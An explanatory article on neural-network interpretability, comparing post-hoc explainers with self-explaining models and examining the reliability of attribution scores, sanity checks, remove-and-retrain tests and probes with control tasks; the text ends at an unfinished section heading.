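# Probes, post-hoc explainers and models that explain themselves

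## What separates a post-hoc explainer from a model that explains itself?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps grouped into layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer holds for a particular input is called an activation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer holds a separate activation for each token. Training automatically adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones, without anyone recording what any single weight is for.

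A network can be accurate for reasons that nobody has checked. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of networks that predicted which pneumonia patients would fare badly much more accurately than older methods did. In the training records, patients with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster and with more attention. A network that relies on this pattern will rate asthmatics as low-risk, and its accuracy on the records will look excellent.

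Camburu calls the model under study the "target model" and whatever produces the explanation the "explainer". Some common explainers produce attributions, which are scores for how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. If a model gives the sentence "The movie was very good." four stars out of five, an attribution might credit three of the stars to "good" and one to "very". One way to get these scores is to differentiate the output with respect to each input, on the idea that an input matters if a small change to it changes the output a lot. Other common explainers use a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the target's outputs. LIME, a well-known example, makes many altered copies of one input, records the target's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural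 Language Processing*, warn that the surrogate and the target may reach their outputs by completely different mechanisms.

Other explainers use the target model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from those activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one recognizable thing. A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests one on a model given extra training (fine-tuning) to play the game Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word, "tree", without using it. A second language model receives the first model's activations and answers questions about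 them, and its answers reveal both the goal and the word.

A post-hoc explainer computes its explanations after the target model has been trained, and the target's predictions do not depend on it. A self-explaining model produces both a prediction and an explanation of it, using the same weights or the same computation. The oldest examples are linear regression and small decision trees, whose coefficients or branches both determine the prediction and explain it.

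### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Suppose a man drives to work along the river out of habit but tells a passenger that he does it to avoid traffic lights. The river road does have fewer lights, so the passenger believes him, but the explanation is false. Testing it would require removing the lights from the other road and seeing whether he changed his route. The equivalent test for a neural network is a causal intervention, which means changing an input or an activation and observing whether the output changes.

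Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this test into a definition. Somebody intervenes on the model, by masking a word or altering an internal variable, and the score of the output changes by Δ. Let Δ̂ be the change that the explanation alone implies, worked out without running the altered model. The explanation is faithful, with respect to a given family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if

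|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

and if training has prepared the model for interventions of that kind. The second condition is there because a model that receives an input unlike anything in its training may react to the oddity of the input, and the change in output then reveals little about the missing word. The definition comes from Guide Labs, a developer that designed its own model to satisfy it, so it is hardly a neutral yardstick. It does have the merit that anyone with access to the model can check it. It also makes faithfulness relative: an explanation may predict the effect of masking words perfectly well and be useless for predicting anything else.

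*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes introspective explanations, which come from the decision process itself, from post-hoc rationalisations, in which another system observes the decision and constructs a reason for it with no more information than any other observer might have. An end user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

### Four questions about an explainer

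Calling an explainer "separate" or "decoupled" bundles together several facts that can come apart. Four yes-or-no questions pull them apart:

1. Does the explainer share the target's weights?
2. Does it read the target's activations, or only inputs and outputs?
3. Did someone train it after the target, with the target frozen, that is, with its weights held fixed?
4. Does the explanation affect the prediction?

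| Explainer | Shares weights? | Reads activations? | Trained later, target frozen? | Affects the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | Has none of its own; runs through the target's | Indirectly | No training | No |
| Surrogate model (LIME) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Probe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verbalizer from another model family | No | Yes | Yes | No |
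| Verbalizer, fine-tuned copy of the target | At the start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verbalizer, unchanged copy of the target | Yes | Yes | No training | No |
| Chatbot explaining its own answer | Yes | In principle | No | Possibly, if the explanation comes first |
| Word selector inside a classifier | Partly; two modules of one model | No | No; trained jointly | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | Yes | No; trained jointly | Yes |

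The last two rows are self-explaining architectures. In the word selector, one module picks a few words from the text and a second predicts from those words alone. In a concept bottleneck, the network first scores a list of human-named properties and then computes its output from those scores.

A decoupled explainer is one whose output plays no part in the target's prediction, so the fourth question determines whether an explainer is decoupled. Most decoupled explainers also have their own weights, but verbalizers show that this separation is a matter of degree. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the options. One method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation from the target into a language model as it processes a prompt about that activation. If that language model is the target itself, it needs no further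 training, and the explainer and target have identical weights. If it is a different model, researchers must first fit a mapping that translates one model's activations into the other's. A second method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, always fine-tunes the verbalizer, so even one that starts as an exact copy of the target ends up somewhat different from it.

The target can also diverge from the explainer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an auditor will often have a fine-tuned version of the model for which a verbalizer exists. Training a new verbalizer for each version would cost more than the audit, so the experiment adds a small set of weights to the target and leaves the verbalizer unchanged. In a more extreme case, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) has Qwen3-4B describe activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model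 from another developer and twice the size. The first stage of training adjusts only an adapter that passes Llama's activations to Qwen.

None of this changes the answer to the fourth question. Even the unchanged copy describes the activation separately from the target's own computation, and the target would have produced the same output if nobody had asked for a description. A chatbot is harder to classify. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, which makes it a self-explaining model by the usual definition. But if it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation has no more influence on the answer than a probe's reading would.

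### The level of description

How finely an explanation describes the model is a separate issue. A low-level feature is a small unit of input or representation, such as a pixel, a word, a neuron, or a direction in activation space that tracks some surface pattern. A concept is a property at the level people use when giving reasons, such as "the user is asking for medical advice". Usage varies, and Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs apply "concept" to anything a human expert could recognize in a text, from sports in general to the counting of ranked-choice ballots, including sarcasm and formal tone.

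A model that explains itself does not necessarily give higher-level explanations than a separate explainer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts self-explaining image models by whether they explain in terms of regions of pixels, patterns such as textures and colours, or whole objects. Separate explainers cover much the same range. A gradient method scores pixels, while Camburu also lists explainers that measure how much a user-defined concept, such as curls, matters to a prediction. A researcher can use the same few lines of code to train a probe for nouns or for requests for medical advice. Preferring concepts to pixels or words is therefore not in itself a reason to choose a self-explaining model over a separate explainer.

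### Where the literature draws the line

Authors agree that post-hoc explainers differ from models that explain themselves, but disagree about where to draw the line. Camburu distinguishes them by training. A self-explanatory model usually learns to predict and explain jointly, so the explaining part shapes the predictor, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the predictor unchanged. Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish them by timing. An explanation is self-explaining if it arises as part of the prediction process and post-hoc if it takes an additional operation afterwards. This criterion is harder to apply than it sounds. In their own classification of 50 papers, differentiating the output with respect to the input appears in both categories.

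Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use a criterion they call causal necessity, under which a method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. This criterion is close to the fourth question above and is the easiest of the tests to check by experiment. Methods can still meet it to different degrees. Some concept bottlenecks maintain performance with a side channel that carries information past the concepts, so the concepts account for only part of the output. Gao and colleagues still count these models as intrinsic. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) is stricter in another way. It reserves the label "inherently interpretable" for models that are explainable without intervention by their designers, which excludes all concept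 bottlenecks.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe two opposing schools. The intrinsic school holds that only a model designed to be explained can have a faithful explanation. The post-hoc school takes whatever model training has produced and holds that a faithful explanation is possible, however hard to find. They judge that neither school has had much success, though this is a position paper and the judgement rests on a reading of the literature, not a count. They note that intrinsic designs usually constrain only part of the network. A neural modular network, for example, answers a question by running a readable program such as find-max-num(filter(find())), but each step in the program is an ordinary opaque network. Post-hoc researchers have alternated between proposing methods and debunking them. Their methods come with no guarantees,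 so a faithful one could appear without anyone being able to recognize it.

The same paper identifies three newer approaches, which fit neither school because they change how the target learns without prescribing its architecture. In the first, developers keep an external explainer and train the target so that the explainer's output accurately describes it. The explanation usually also feeds into the prediction, for instance when the target receives only the features the explainer has kept. A known problem is that an explainer trained jointly with the predictor can end up encoding the answer in its choice of features, which makes the explainer part of the black box.

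Another approach makes faithfulness measurable by training the target model on inputs with pieces missing. Deleting a word and observing how the output changes then becomes a fair test of the word's importance, and a search procedure can look for the explanation that scores best. As in any post-hoc method, the search happens after training and doesn't change the prediction, but it works only because the model was trained on incomplete inputs.

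The remaining approach is to have the model explain itself in words, as chatbots do. Such an explanation could in principle draw on everything that produced the prediction. But developers have trained models on examples of good explanations written by people who could not see how the model worked. Madsen and colleagues conclude that this training rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful, and in 2024 they knew of no remedy.

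Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, doubt that the line is clear ("ante-hoc" is another word for intrinsic). They argue that a transparent model does not explain anything until somebody interprets it. A reader can inspect any branch of a decision tree with thousands of branches but cannot take in the whole tree, so someone has to extract a short rule that covers the case at hand. An algorithm can do this, for example by comparing two neighbouring leaves and reporting the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. The result is post-hoc, in that a separate procedure computed it after training, but it is exactly true of the tree. *GFGE* (2026) makes the same point in its definitions, where even an intrinsically interpretable model needs someone to communicate the relevant result.

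The objection is valid, but mainly against using timing as the test. Sokol and Vogt themselves suggest a better test, which is where the information in an explanation comes from. The rule from the tree uses the tree's own structure and features, while a surrogate model's rule describes the surrogate. Ji and colleagues give a similar example using Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a payoff among players. The post-hoc method SHAP uses the formula to score the features of a finished model, and a network called SASANet has it built into how it predicts.

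People can misread an explanation even when it comes from the model itself. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues (2022) in which people looked at an accurate drawing of a decision tree and had to name its most important feature. They tended to choose the one at the root, where the first split occurs, which is a plausible answer but not necessarily the right one.

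## What do importance scores for pixels and words leave out?

The people in that study had to name the tree's most important feature, but "important" has several meanings. A feature can be important because a small change to it would change the output, because the output would be different without it, or because it deserves a share of the credit for the output. Attribution methods differ in which of these they measure, but software displays their results the same way, as a heat map over an image or shading on words, so a reader can easily mistake one kind of importance for another.

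### How the methods compute their scores

Gradient scores are the simplest kind of importance score. Let f(x) be the target's output for one class, such as its score for "bird", and let xᵢ be the brightness of one pixel. The gradient score of that pixel is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes while the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the pixels. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores are the weights w₁ and w₂. For text, the method differentiates with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model, then combines the results into one score per word.

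A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If the classifier is already certain that it has a bird, its output may have levelled off, and the gradient can be close to zero for the very pixels that made it certain. Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline input x̄, often a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

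IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Several variants are meant to produce a cleaner picture. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, which produces crisp outlines. GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer of an image network and produces a coarse blob.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the target. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and the full procedure is as follows:

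1. Divide the input into pieces, such as the five words of "The movie was very good." or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies with random pieces removed. Describe each copy by a list z of ones and zeros, where zᵢ = 1 if piece i is still there, and call the target's output for it f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit the linear model g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², usually allowing only a few of the coefficients to differ from zero.

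The coefficient bᵢ is the score of piece i. The copies are a random sample, so the scores have sampling error, one of several sources of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates. The user also has to choose which model output to fit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the original method fits a straight line to a probability, even though the line can go below 0 or above 1. Fitting the model's raw class scores (logits) avoids this problem, but the coefficients then measure changes in a quantity further from the final decision.

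For Shapley values, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest take baseline values. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders of the n features:

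φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the marginal contribution of i to S. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the standard tool, samples them. It also averages the absent features over the training data, whereas integrated gradients usually uses a single baseline.

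### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a bank's model decides whether to approve a loan based on whether the applicant has a steady job (x₁) and whether she has a guarantor (x₂). An AND model approves only people with both, while an OR model approves anyone with at least one. Both models output 1 for an applicant who has both and 0 for the baseline applicant, who has neither. The applicant with both wants to know whether she would still get the loan without the guarantor. She would under the OR model but not under the AND model.

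With two features, both weights in the Shapley formula equal ½. Under AND, the guarantor contributes 0 when it is added first, because one fact alone does not secure the loan, and 1 when it is added second. Its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Under OR, it contributes 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, because the job has already secured the loan. Its value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The job gets the same score by symmetry, so both models have Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5).

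An unweighted linear fit over the four possible applicants gives the same result. Each slope is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it, which is ½ − 0 = 0.5 for AND and 1 − ½ = 0.5 for OR. The fits differ only in their intercepts, −0.25 for AND and 0.25 for OR, and attribution tools do not present the intercept as any feature's importance.

LIME's closeness weights help here. If the real applicant has a weight of 1, applicants with one fact removed have 0.5 and the applicant with neither fact has 0.25, the slopes become 0.67 for AND and 0.33 for OR. The true effects of removing one fact are 1 for AND and 0 for OR, and the slopes approach these values as the weights fall more steeply with distance. Gradients need a continuous version of each model, such as x₁x₂ for AND and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR.

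| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when one input goes to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Slopes, unweighted linear fit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Slopes, weighted fit | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, which is 1 in both the AND and OR models. The effects of removing each input separately add up to 2 under AND and 0 under OR, so no set of scores that sums to 1 can match them. The scores leave out the interaction between the inputs, and this happens just as easily when the inputs are the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of pixels or words.

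### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust these methods.

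The user wants to know how the model behaves as one feature varies within a small range around its present value, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower her chances. She has some rule for turning the scores into a verdict. Call the rule's sensitivity the rate of correct verdicts it can guarantee across all models where the output falls, and its specificity the rate it can guarantee across all models where the output rises. The theorem states that

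specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, so she already reaches this bound.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within a range around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside that range, as a black image nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside the range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, meet the second assumption. Complete and linear scores depend on what the model does on the way to the baseline, so one can leave the model unchanged near the input and change it farther away until the score takes any chosen value. A model whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore get the same score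 as one whose output falls.

This is a worst-case result. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour most methods recover correctly. Plain gradients are neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they perfectly identify a model's sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The methods covered by the theorem may also work better on the networks people train than on the ones in the proof.

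To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved individual features up and down to see how the output changed, then compared the changes with what the scores implied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but none of the methods did on images. The results for tables matter more, because the image test treats each pixel as a separate feature and hardly anyone needs to know what a single pixel does. People do draw conclusions about single features in tables. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome.

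### Do the scores depend on the model at all?

More basically, an explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (a saliency map is a pixel attribution). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what digits or shoes look like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The experiments used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

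Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of the bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which contains the bird. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces images very similar to some of these maps. The fact that a map looks sensible is therefore poor evidence that it describes the model.

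Later work weakened the case against particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so trained and untrained networks might both be right to highlight it. They built tasks in which they knew what should be highlighted. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one.

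*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more serious problem with the randomisation test. The test gives maps higher scores for changing, so pure noise, which changes every time, scores very well. A faithful map may also rightly stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make that surface affect the output, and the map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation, which fails the test, clearly beat plain gradients at predicting which regions would affect the output when blurred.

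Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but passing it shows little. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps from its own image classifier and presents the large changes in those maps as evidence in their favour.

### Removing the pixels that matter

Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether accuracy collapses. But a model can behave differently on perturbed images than on ordinary ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the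 collapse therefore came from the first network not having been trained on such images, which still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method under study, blanks out the top fraction, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A better ranking removes more of the useful information, so it lowers accuracy more. They ran this on three image datasets, training five networks for each condition. The results on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed were as follows.

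| Pixels removed according to | Accuracy of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |

All three basic methods did worse than chance, partly because they ranked pixels by signed score, which puts a pixel with a large negative score at the bottom of the list. Squaring the scores before ranking brought the methods slightly above chance. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps of noisy copies of the image before averaging them, did far better than anything else in the table.

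Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose behaviour the map is meant to explain. It can rely on redundant pixels that the original ignored. It may also infer the label from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the same test on small photographs and found that GradCAM did identify pixels that mattered, whereas accuracy dropped only after integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had been used to remove 70% of the pixels. Another method matched GradCAM's score once its map was smoothed.

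In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred existing attribution maps and ran the test again. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. It still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though often by a small amount. The test favours removing pixels in solid blocks. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random 90% of the pixels left a retrained network with 62.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 5.3%, even though neither choice of pixels involved a model. This may account for part of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects while the basic methods removed scattered pixels. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the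 model.

### Changing only the last layer

People generally apply attribution methods without considering how the target model was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can safely be ignored. They froze image networks that had been pre-trained in several ways and trained only a new classifier on top, which made up less than a tenth of the parameters. They call this classifier a probe, but here it makes the prediction that the attribution explains. To test how well the attributions located a class, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured the share of the class's positive attribution that fell in the correct cell.

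Switching the loss used to train this last part from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy had a large effect. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, makes the classes compete, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. With the new loss, the share LRP placed in the correct cell rose from 52% to 92% on a backbone called DINO and from 19% to 51% on one called CLIP. Integrated gradients and LIME improved too.

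The explanation Gairola and colleagues offer lies in how cross-entropy turns scores into probabilities. If the classes have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of class c is

exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore doesn't fix the level of any single class score, which is what attribution methods usually explain. Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers that differ only by such a shift and make the same predictions. LRP put 65.7% of the positive attribution in the correct cell for one and 11.9% for the other. Training with binary cross-entropy instead does fix the level of each score.

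Replacing the single linear layer with three B-cos layers also raised the localisation score for integrated gradients on DINO from 70% to 89%, and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. B-cos layers push weights to line up with the inputs they respond to. Ordinary layers did not have this effect, and on ImageNet they made the attributions less well localised. Changing the loss did not consistently improve GradCAM or the product of input and gradient on conventional networks.

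Interpreting attributions therefore requires taking training into account, at least for the methods that improved. Two maps may differ because of a choice that has no effect on any prediction. For gradient-based methods, explaining the probability or the gap between two classes partly solves this, because the shift cancels. The higher percentages do not show that the maps are more faithful. A network may use the background to recognise a bird, and a faithful map would then highlight the background. Classifiers trained with different losses are also different models, so a better localised map may be just as accurate as the other, but for a model that relies more on the object itself.

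### Questions the scores can answer

Even with the failures these tests reveal, attribution scores are useful when the question matches what the method computes, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Gradients reliably describe the effects of very small changes. Shapley values divide credit according to stated rules, and "half each" is a fair division for both of the bank's models. The applicant would be mistaken only if she read it as a prediction of what would happen without her guarantor.

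Maps can also show which of several objects a classifier is using, as they did with the espresso and the baboon. The 2025 results of Gairola and colleagues support this use, provided the last layers are suitably trained. This is valuable when someone suspects that a model recognises a disease from the hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME for this kind of purpose with people who had to choose between classifiers or work out why one should not be trusted, and reported that the explanations were useful. The exact scores don't have to be right for these uses. A user who finds the watermark highlighted can test whether the model relies on it by covering it up.

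The direct way to find out what would happen if something changed is to change it and run the model again. One extra run of the bank's model would answer the applicant's question. The number of runs grows quickly when the question covers many features and many possible values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking ten pixels of a watermark for a small effect takes roughly 20,000 runs if the test must detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms. This calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Covering the watermark also produces an image unlike those in training, which is the problem that training on incomplete inputs is meant to solve.

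## Does a successful probe show that a model uses the information?

Properties such as the truth of a statement or the formality of a letter can't be covered up like a watermark, which is a patch of pixels. Researchers therefore usually look in a language model's activations to find out whether it registers these properties, and the standard tool for this is a probe.

### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe for truth, a researcher would:

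1. Collect a few thousand statements and label each one y = 1 if it is true and y = 0 if it is false.
2. Run the frozen target model on every statement and record its activation h at one layer and one token, often the last.
3. Fit a logistic classifier p = σ(w·h + b). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true.
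4. Test the classifier on statements that played no part in the fitting, and repeat for other layers.

Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The vector w has one number for each coordinate of the activation, so it is also a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far each activation lies along that direction.

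A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If nine words in ten are not names, a probe for names can reach 90% accuracy by always answering "not a name". Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

People take a high score as evidence that the information is present in the activation, that it is easy to read out, and that the model uses it to produce its output. The test in step 4 provides no direct evidence for the third claim.

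Suppose a model decides whether a restaurant review is favourable, and its final activation has two coordinates. The first measures how favourable the review is, and the model outputs "favourable" when this coordinate is above zero. The second is 1 if the review uses formal language and −1 if it doesn't, and nothing later in the model uses it. A probe for formality will learn to use only the second coordinate and score 100%. Setting that coordinate to zero for every review changes no output.

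Real networks may carry unused information because an earlier layer needed it or because it matters for other kinds of input.

### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its success may be its own. A probe for parts of speech could simply memorise that "dog" is a noun, provided the activation reveals which word it belongs to. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. "Dog" might always be tag 17. Knowledge of grammar is useless for this control task, and the probe can succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as

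selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. It was far better at memorising the random tags but barely more accurate on the real ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

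Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

The method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from the model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To control for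 this, one set of probes was trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

A weakness of control tasks is that success on them isn't due to the probe alone. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations contain information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example, a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

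### When the activation contains the whole input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more fundamental objection. Let S be a sentence, R the model's activations for it and T the property of interest. The mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T, where H(T) is the uncertainty before seeing R and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model computes R from S, and no computation can add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, then R identifies S, and the inequality also holds in the other direction. Hence

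I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. On this view, a probe that finds the property in the activations is no different from one that learns the task itself. A researcher who wants to measure the information should use the most powerful probe available, but a perfect probe would reveal only facts about the language, not the model.

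Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences get different activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard decoder-only language models, the kind behind today's chatbots. With probability one, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token, and training preserves this. The theorem requires smooth functions and can fail when numbers are rounded, but they found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons across six models. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions.

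Information about a prompt is therefore almost automatically present in a model's activations. For example, 7,387 is not prime, because it equals 83 × 89. An activation that identifies a prompt containing this number also determines whether the number is prime, even if the model cannot factorise anything. A probe with enough power and training data could extract the answer, but the probe would be doing the factorising.

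The usual reply is that probing should measure how easily information can be extracted, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend. A linear probe is a rough test of this. Later layers start by taking weighted sums of the activation, as the probe does, so what a linear probe can read is also readily available to them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a finer measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A property that is easy to read takes few bits. The paper repeats Hewitt and Liang's experiments and reports that this measure works without their careful tuning of the probe's size.

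I find this reply convincing as a defence of simple probes, but it does not show that a model uses the information a probe can easily read. Formality in the review model, for example, is extremely easy to read.

### Removing the property and watching the output

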